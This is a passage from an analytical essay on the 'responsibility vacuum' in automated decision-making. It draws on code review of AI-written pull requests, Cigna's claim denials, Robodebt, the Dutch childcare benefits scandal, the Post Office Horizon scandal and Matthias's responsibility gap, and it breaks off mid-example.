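Romanchuk and Bondar define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that took effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They explain how vacuums arise by comparing two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is a person's verification capacity, the number she can examine and understand in that time. If G is no larger than H, she can examine every decision she approves. If G is much larger, she still has authority over all the decisions but can understand only some of them.

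Their main example is code review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request. Automated tests run on it, a colleague reviews it, and if she approves, the change is merged into the program. Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a pull request. H is then 480 ÷ 20, or 24 pull requests a day.

| Pull requests a day (G) | G ÷ H | Minutes available for each | Share she could examine fully |
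|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 24 | All |
| 60 | 2.5 | 8 | 40% |
| 480 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

With 20 pull requests a day, she can read them all properly and have 80 minutes left. With 60, she can read 24 properly and approve the other 36 unread, or spend eight minutes on each of the 60. With 480, she has one minute to open and judge each one. A company can increase G by running more AI agents in parallel, but it can increase H much only by hiring more reviewers or making each review quicker.

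A reviewer who is short of time can go by a proxy instead of the code. A proxy is a sign that usually accompanies a good change, such as a green tick showing that the tests have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar think reviewers start to base their approvals on proxies once G exceeds τH. The number τ (the Greek letter tau) depends on the complexity of the decisions and the reviewer's expertise and tools. If she needed at least ten minutes to understand a pull request, τ would be 2 and she could review 48 a day. At 60 a day, she would be relying on proxies. Romanchuk and Bondar expect the shift to proxies to be sudden. They argue that below some minimum time, review stops influencing the decision at all.

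Passed tests show a reviewer that the program still runs and does what the existing tests check, but not that those tests were sufficient or that the change does what anyone wanted. A benefits program that wrongly refused everybody over 60 would pass all its tests if none of them included an applicant over 60. An investigator might later find that the reviewer approved the change because of the test result, and that the only evidence for that result was the AI agent's own report.

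### Do more tests help?

Companies often respond to faulty code by adding tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can leave reviewers understanding less, for two reasons. First, the reviewer still has only eight minutes for each pull request, and she spends more of them on test results because they are quicker to read than code. Second, after months of this she is out of practice, and her colleagues no longer expect anyone to read the code closely. If she then needed 30 minutes to understand a pull request instead of 20, H, the number she can understand in a day, would fall from 24 to 16.

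Tests could also have the opposite effect, because catching typing mistakes and broken connections leaves the reviewer free to think about what the change is for. If the tests cut the time she needs to ten minutes, H rises to 48. Only measurements could show which effect is larger, and Romanchuk and Bondar's preprint contains no data. They write that their argument requires only that τ exists, whatever its value.

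This makes the argument hard to refute but less useful. Any reviewer can be given more decisions than she can handle, and so could clerks with paper files. A company needs to know whether it has reached that limit. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools and training can raise the limit, and reply that some higher rate of decisions would still exceed it. That is true, but a company doesn't have to produce decisions at that rate.

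The reviewer could also read a sample. If 5 per cent of her 480 pull requests are faulty and she reads 24 chosen at random, her sample has about a 72 per cent chance of including a faulty one. She would learn something about the day's work as a whole, but not which of the 456 unread pull requests were faulty. The model's assumptions rule out this solution, although Romanchuk and Bondar list responsibility for whole batches among their remedies.

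The argument applies only to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes are expensive. Merging code is one of its examples, but programmers can often undo a merge. The model therefore fits a payment that the company can't recover better than an ordinary code change.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to review at a software company when G rose quickly. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests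 as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a comment. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but her approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if H had stayed the same while G rose.

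However, comments are a poor measure of H. A reviewer may read every line and have nothing to add, and a professional programmer can clearly write more than three comments a month. Silent approval was already the most common result when people still wrote nearly all the code, so a human approval at this company may have been weak evidence of understanding even then.

He and colleagues found no sign that the code suddenly got worse. Developers merged 91 per cent of pull requests at the start of the period and 85 per cent at the end, which He and colleagues regard as a slight decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. If reviewers had been letting through much more broken code, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. But these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

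Reversal rates also don't measure whether anyone understood the changes. A change can work perfectly even if nobody at the company can explain it, and a reviewer who fully understands a change can still miss a mistake in it. A company could therefore have thousands of responsibility vacuums and still reverse few changes.

The problem at this company seems to have been the amount of work more than careless review of AI code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI code were just as likely to get a human review. People wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first review to the merge. Late in the study period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, without requiring a person to approve them.

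This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and an explicit target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of the gap.

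Human review was rarest for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", whose work showed strong signs of AI automation. The share of their pull requests that a human reviewed fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent counting only projects active throughout the period. But the share was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between this group and other programmers.

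Two analyses of individual pull requests seem to disagree about how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, and found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without any explicit review. Contributions from people with little ownership of the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code that humans wrote alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments than those from humans, even though developers merged agents' work faster. It interprets the comments as a sign that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work. But comments can also come from software. Review bots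 wrote about half of all comments at He and colleagues' company, which is why their study counted only human comments.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Some doctors at the American health insurer Cigna apparently spent only seconds on each decision they approved. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending a minute on each would have taken her more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

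The PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said, "We literally click and submit."

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna told him by letter that it was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

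Cigna's case differs from Romanchuk and Bondar's model, in which reviewers read decisions at first and are gradually overwhelmed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore often paid these claims without reviewing them. PxDx allowed it to deny the kinds of claims it had previously paid, still without anyone reading the file.

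People at Cigna also understood the system's overall effects. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. In a company presentation, they estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, and they warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Even if nobody understood a particular patient's denial, somebody had approved a change that was expected to cause thousands of denials, just as somebody at the benefits office had chosen the pass mark of 45.

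Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx was meant to speed up payments, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

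This disagreement is partly about what the doctor had to understand. A doctor who compares a diagnosis code with a policy can tell that the claim doesn't meet the policy, but she can't tell whether van Terheyden needed his blood test without knowing something about him.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director, one of the company's doctors, to decide whether care was medically necessary. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors controlled it, but Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was only deciding whether the case could continue, and courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs'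 factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors merely pressed a button.

Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also barred three of the six plaintiffs from suing over the use of PxDx. Cigna had produced evidence that the system never reviewed their claims, and they had no evidence that it did. These patients had sued over the wrong process, which suggests how hard it was for outsiders to tell what had produced a denial.

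No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims adequately. The two sides state in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, that they have mostly finished producing documents, including nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna. They ask the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. When they filed, the trial was set for 30 November 2027. Other patients are bringing a similar case in Connecticut.

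### Is more time enough?

People with plenty of time may also approve a machine's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence once the suggestion appears. Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish it from the problem they model, because a reviewer with one minute for each pull request has to rely on proxies however sceptical she is. If automation bias is strong, reducing her workload will only partly improve her reviews.

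In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right, but for only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent. Experience helped, but even they misclassified more than half the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. They also had only 50 scans to classify, far fewer than the 480 pull requests the overloaded reviewer gets each day.

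Training people to use AI may not prevent this either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI to diagnose cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received error-free advice scored about 85 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. With so few doctors, the size of the effect is uncertain.

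The effect may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier, but the two earlier experiments with members of the public gave the same result. If people defer to any confident advice, a supervisor's note on a paper file could have misled the clerk as easily as the score of 38. Automating an office may then replace one source of unexamined approvals with another, though software can lead to far more of them in a day.

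### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments rely on human approval to make automated decisions acceptable. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid agencies from letting software decide alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule the software, or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argues from experiments and the record of real agencies that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies assume they can. They overlook an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

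A ban on fully automated decisions is particularly easy to satisfy without improving anything. The benefits office could comply by keeping the clerk to press the button, even if she handles ninety files a day. Requiring that she be free to overrule the score would change little, because she already is. Requiring meaningful involvement would be closer to what Romanchuk and Bondar call capacity, but someone would have to define such involvement and find a way to check for it, since the office's records don't show whether she reads the files.

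Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. An agency can justify software it could not otherwise defend by promising that a human overseer will catch its errors. When the overseer misses one, the agency and the supplier can blame her, which puts her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would therefore require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes.

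His evidence shows that people are unreliable at catching errors, but not that their checks are worthless. A reviewer who catches one mistake in five still saves some applicants from a wrongful refusal, provided she introduces fewer mistakes than she catches. What she checks, and for whom, may also matter. Two Cigna doctors signed van Terheyden's denial, and the second cited his records. The doctor who overturned it did not work for Cigna and read the medical record for a single disputed case. Few patients reach such a review. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

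## What happened when public bodies automated their decisions?

Many public offices no longer require an official to approve each decision, even by pressing a button. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how two Dutch agencies came to work this way over several decades, and asked what happened to their officials' discretion.

### From street to screen to system

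Bovens and Zouridis start with street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in what they grant or refuse. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants were street-level bureaucrats. They knew many of the students, sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. One girl got less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

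Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To print standard letters, officials had to sort their decisions into standard categories, and for that they needed the same information about everybody, so automating the letters made the earlier steps more uniform too. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in students' forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected to the result. When students began sending their data electronically, the agency needed fewer typists. In the last stage, the system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design the system, manage it, or answer questions and complaints.

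Speeding fines changed more abruptly. A Dutch police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras photographed number plates and a computer sent out fixed fines. The new law didn't allow a reduction for a missing sign.

System designers, lawyers and computer experts now interpreted the law as they turned it into a program. An official who misread the rule on students' travel costs would have got some grants wrong, but the designers' reading, which an administrative court later rejected, went into the program that handled everyone's grant. Bovens and Zouridis point out that courts and superiors could check an official's decision in a single case, while it was unclear who checked the designers. Dutch politicians had approved the budgets and legal changes without ever openly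 debating whether they wanted this kind of office.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and they don't claim that it fits teaching or nursing. They expect automation in these agencies to lead to more automation, because laws of the form "if this, then that" are the easiest to program, and an agency that has invested in a system will press for more laws like that.

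In 2018 Denmark's parliament passed a bill on "digital-ready legislation", and ministries must now consider whether software could apply a law they are drafting. The government gives the state pension as an example of a suitable subject, since it depends on facts such as age, citizenship and country of residence that are already in public registers. Social work is much less suitable because caseworkers have to use their judgement.

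Plesner and Justesen (2022), in *The Double Darkness of Digitalization*, drew on 19 interviews with managers, lawyers, technical specialists and others who dealt with such laws. Nobody they spoke to seemed to feel responsible for the outcome. A mathematician described settling with an official, over several meetings, which data a model should use. A legal expert described developers who give a lawyer 500 slides and a week to object. The lawyer sends back a long list of reservations. The developers then tell their manager that they have dealt with the reservations as well as they could and that the lawyers think it looks good. The manager, who knows little about law or software, has to decide. The same expert mentioned a large IT system that had produced unlawful results, and thought each person involved had been "sure someone had that under control".

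Plesner and Justesen call this a double darkness because even the people making the choices can't see the whole process, and because the choices are democratically doubtful, since they affect citizens' rights without much public debate. They found no sign that anyone was deliberately hiding anything. Their evidence is mainly what insiders said about their own work, and they did not follow a particular law to see whether citizens were worse off. Committees also drafted confusing laws long before anyone thought of automating them. But the study shows how people can lose track of who decided something even when everyone involved wants the process to be clear.

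### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit claimants declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could mean an overpayment. Each year, compliance officers contacted the claimants in about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From 2015 the department automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. By late 2016, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the department was issuing more than 20,000 notices a week.

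By law, a claimant's benefit for a fortnight depended on what she earned in that fortnight. The program often had only a total for a longer period, so it divided the total evenly. The Australian financial year runs from July to June and has 26 fortnights. Suppose a claimant earns $26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

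| For each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

With averaged earnings of $1,000 a fortnight, she appears to be $900 over the limit and to have been overpaid by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,850. In many cases the department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her total to $6,435. She was entitled to all of the $6,500 in benefits she had received, so she owed nothing.

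Her employer could have prevented this by reporting that she worked only from July to December, but employers didn't have to be that precise. She could also have made things worse by cooperating. The department's letter told claimants to go online and check the employer's name and the amount earned, and she would have confirmed the $26,000 because it was correct. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), found that claimants got no warning that the department would use this answer to average their income and raise a debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed because they often work irregular hours and the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

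The department had reversed the burden of proof. Compliance officers no longer had to establish that a debt existed; claimants had to show that it didn't, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. They also sent letters to addresses that were years out of date, and anyone who didn't reply got a debt based on averaged income. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact.

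Staff knew something was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had done such reviews by hand, understood the averaging error well but had no power to correct it. She told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) that she had warned her superiors about false debts. Managers told officers like her to direct callers back to the website. The commission later recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and set up a proper way to respond to what they report.

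In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for the cabinet said that no new law was necessary. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

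The bodies that should have caught the problem did not stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The same year, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of the ruling. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer in the department, also raised concerns in 2017. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

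Two months later, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed $1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

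The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. Almost three years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gave its conclusions on six of those people. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to it could not be used in a criminal court.

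Both findings of corruption are about misleading other officials, and neither assigns responsibility for the debts or for the decision to average people's income. The inquiries established in detail who wrote, approved and concealed what, but not who deserved blame for the harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the amount after the end of the year. From 2013 the office used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

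Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the official who received a high-scoring application could see the file but not why the model had picked it. He was like the benefits clerk who sees a score of 38, except that the score only meant he should look closer, and he could still find that everything was in order.

The damage came mainly from how the office handled cases that were not fully in order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state advances €9,000 and she has to pay the other €1,000 herself, but she has proof of paying only €700. She can therefore prove €9,700 of her costs. If the benefit covers 90 per cent of proven costs, she is entitled to €8,730 and should repay €270. Under the office's all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €9,000.

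This rule came from the office's reading of what the law required, not from a computer. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld that reading for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the office could reduce the benefit in proportion. Until then, officials could say the law bound them, while members of parliament could say they had never intended it to be applied so harshly.

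Staff selected some of the victims without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to more than 200 families because they all used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the team suspected of fraud. Three years later Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised in a memo that the office had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

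Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong. The office told them their evidence was incomplete but not which document was missing. When some parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages. Much of what became known came out because two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents.

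In 2020, a parliamentary committee publicly questioned ministers and officials. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. A second parliamentary inquiry looked at Dutch policy on benefit fraud since the 1990s. Its report, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), also found fault with all three branches of government and warned that the same thing could happen again.

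These inquiries identified ministers and senior officials who had known of problems and failed to act, but they spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to say how much belongs to any one person. Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, would ask what each official knew and did. The Palmen memo helps to answer that question for the managers who received it, but not for the judges, who were applying their own earlier rulings.

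### The Post Office and Horizon

The government-owned British Post Office relies on self-employed sub-postmasters to run most of its branches. From 1999 it gave them a computerised accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing amount from the sub-postmaster.

The Post Office's investigators and lawyers decided whom to accuse, but they treated Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. Some of the figures were wrong. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her branch now appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found the bug in her case, but for years errors affecting many other sub-postmasters went undetected. Courts convicted more than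 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

Fujitsu's engineers kept records of known errors and could change a branch's accounts from outside, but staff on the Post Office's helpline could see little of this and often told callers that nobody else was having such problems. In 2010, staff from both companies met to discuss a bug that had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of balance. They warned in their notes that if the bug became widely known, it could affect court cases against sub-postmasters.

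Weeks later, Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial for stealing about £74,000. Nobody told her lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

English law made such cases harder to defend. A 1984 act required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission advised that it was often impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. To challenge that presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults. Like the Australian claimant with her missing payslips, she had no access to the records she needed, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. She also had no formal way to dispute a shortfall within Horizon, and had to accept its figures to go on trading.

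In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office brought far fewer prosecutions after that, but it did not share the advice with people already convicted, who learned of it in 2020. By then, 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a High Court judge had ruled that the early version of Horizon was far from reliable. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

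In July 2025, a quarter of a century after the first branches received Horizon, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report. The volume, which covers the effects on victims and their compensation, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. Williams also concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that early versions of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data was accurate. For much of that time, the sub-postmasters had been moral crumple zones, taking the blame for Horizon's errors. Williams left the detailed question of blame to later volumes.

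### What the software contributed

Software played a different part in each case. Errors in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Robodebt also had some bugs, but its main fault was a calculation that its designers chose and anyone could do on paper. In the Netherlands, the model influenced whom officials checked, but people applied the legal rule that determined how much a family lost. An algorithm too complicated for people to understand was therefore not a central problem in any of the three cases, and was part of the problem only in the Dutch one.

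Automation still mattered. Human Services could not have reviewed 20,000 files a week, roughly fifty times as many as before, by the old method. The scheme's expected savings also depended on keeping staff out of it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. Under the ordinary procedure, a compliance officer would have phoned our invented claimant, learned in a minute that she had been out of work since December, and prevented the error.

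Horizon also took away sub-postmasters' understanding of their own work. A sub-postmaster who kept paper accounts could check them line by line for a mistake. With Horizon, she could see only part of the record, and someone at Fujitsu could change it without her knowledge. The Post Office still held her responsible for the accounts.

The cases fit less well with the claim that automation leaves an organisation's members unable to understand what the organisation does. Taylor understood Robodebt, as did the lawyers who advised against it. Palmen understood what the benefits office had done, and Fujitsu's engineers knew about bugs in Horizon. In each organisation, the people who understood the problem lacked the power to act on it. This separation resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum, but it wasn't caused by too little time to read. Some managers had received the warnings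 and ignored or hid them.

People also concealed much of what outsiders could not find out. Cabinet ministers did not learn about averaging from the 2015 proposal because officials had left it out. Dutch parents couldn't read their files because officials had blacked them out, and Misra's lawyers did not know about the bug because nobody disclosed it. Offices that kept paper files could hide things in the same ways. Plesner and Justesen's picture of well-meaning people who lose track of one another's decisions fits parts of these stories, perhaps including the early design of the Dutch rules, but it would be too generous as an account of the whole.

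Inquiries did eventually connect automated decisions with named people, dates and documents, which counts against the idea that such decisions can't be attributed to anyone. But this took extraordinary powers and effort. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The investigators relied heavily on emails, minutes and legal advice that people had written to each other. A log of the program's calculations would have shown how it arrived at each debt, but not that a manager had misled his colleagues about the program. If software also did the drafting and negotiating, an organisation might leave a different sort of record, and we can't tell from these cases whether it would be better or worse.

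### Looking for automation that worked

All three cases are famous because they went badly. They show how automated decisions can harm people, but not how often this happens or whether offices that use paper do better. A fair comparison would need a sample of automated and manual offices chosen without regard to their results. The three cases may also make automated decisions look harder or easier to attribute than they usually are. Offices that can easily trace their errors may correct them before anyone holds an inquiry, and errors that stay completely hidden never lead to one.

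In a 2000 study cited by Bovens and Zouridis, Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson found that decisions were much better legally when an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, fully supported the officials making them. Most errors occurred when the system supported only part of a decision, because officials relied on it for the rest too. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of their three types. If they are right, keeping the clerk at her screen could produce more mistakes than letting either her or a well-designed program decide alone. But legal correctness is a narrow standard, since a program that perfectly applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have met it until October 2019.

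The traffic fines seem to have worked too. Most drivers paid quickly, few appealed, and the fine no longer depended on the impression a driver made on the police officer. The low rate of appeals is weak evidence that the fines were right, since many people will pay a small fine to avoid trouble. But a photograph of a number plate and a fixed table of fines are easy to understand, and a driver who appealed could get a prosecutor to look at the case.

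American school meals are a better example because they rely on the same basic technique as Robodebt. States match school rolls with the records of families who receive food assistance, and enrol the matching children for free meals without an application. Studies for the US Department of Agriculture have found fewer errors among children enrolled this way than among those whose parents fill in forms. One reason is that another office has already checked the family's income, so the matching involves no estimates.

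Here the government uses a match to give children free meals, and a mistake usually means that it provides a few lunches to children who don't qualify. Canada's software for sorting visa applications is similarly one-sided, since it can approve the eligibility of routine applicants but leaves refusals to officers. The Royal Commission itself accepted that automation could make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent "when done well", as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. One-sided automation can still do harm, because a child whom the match misses may go without a free meal unless her parents know that they can still apply.

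## Who is responsible for a decision that a machine made?

The inquiries into Robodebt and Horizon could trace much of the harm to particular people, because people had chosen the calculation or hidden the errors. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine has learned for itself how to decide. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

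### Control and foresight

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells buyers what its product will do, and they accept responsibility for the results when they use it. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could neither expect nor control the explosion.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors in advance, since the system learns by trial and error. The argument runs as follows:

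1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can foresee or control well enough what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias adds that society can't do without such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap.

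Suppose a bank uses a model that learns from past loans and keeps adjusting itself as customers repay or default. A nurse applies for £8,000 to replace her car, and the model rejects her application. She qualifies under the bank's lending policy, but she works shifts through an agency, and the model has learned to associate irregular pay with default.

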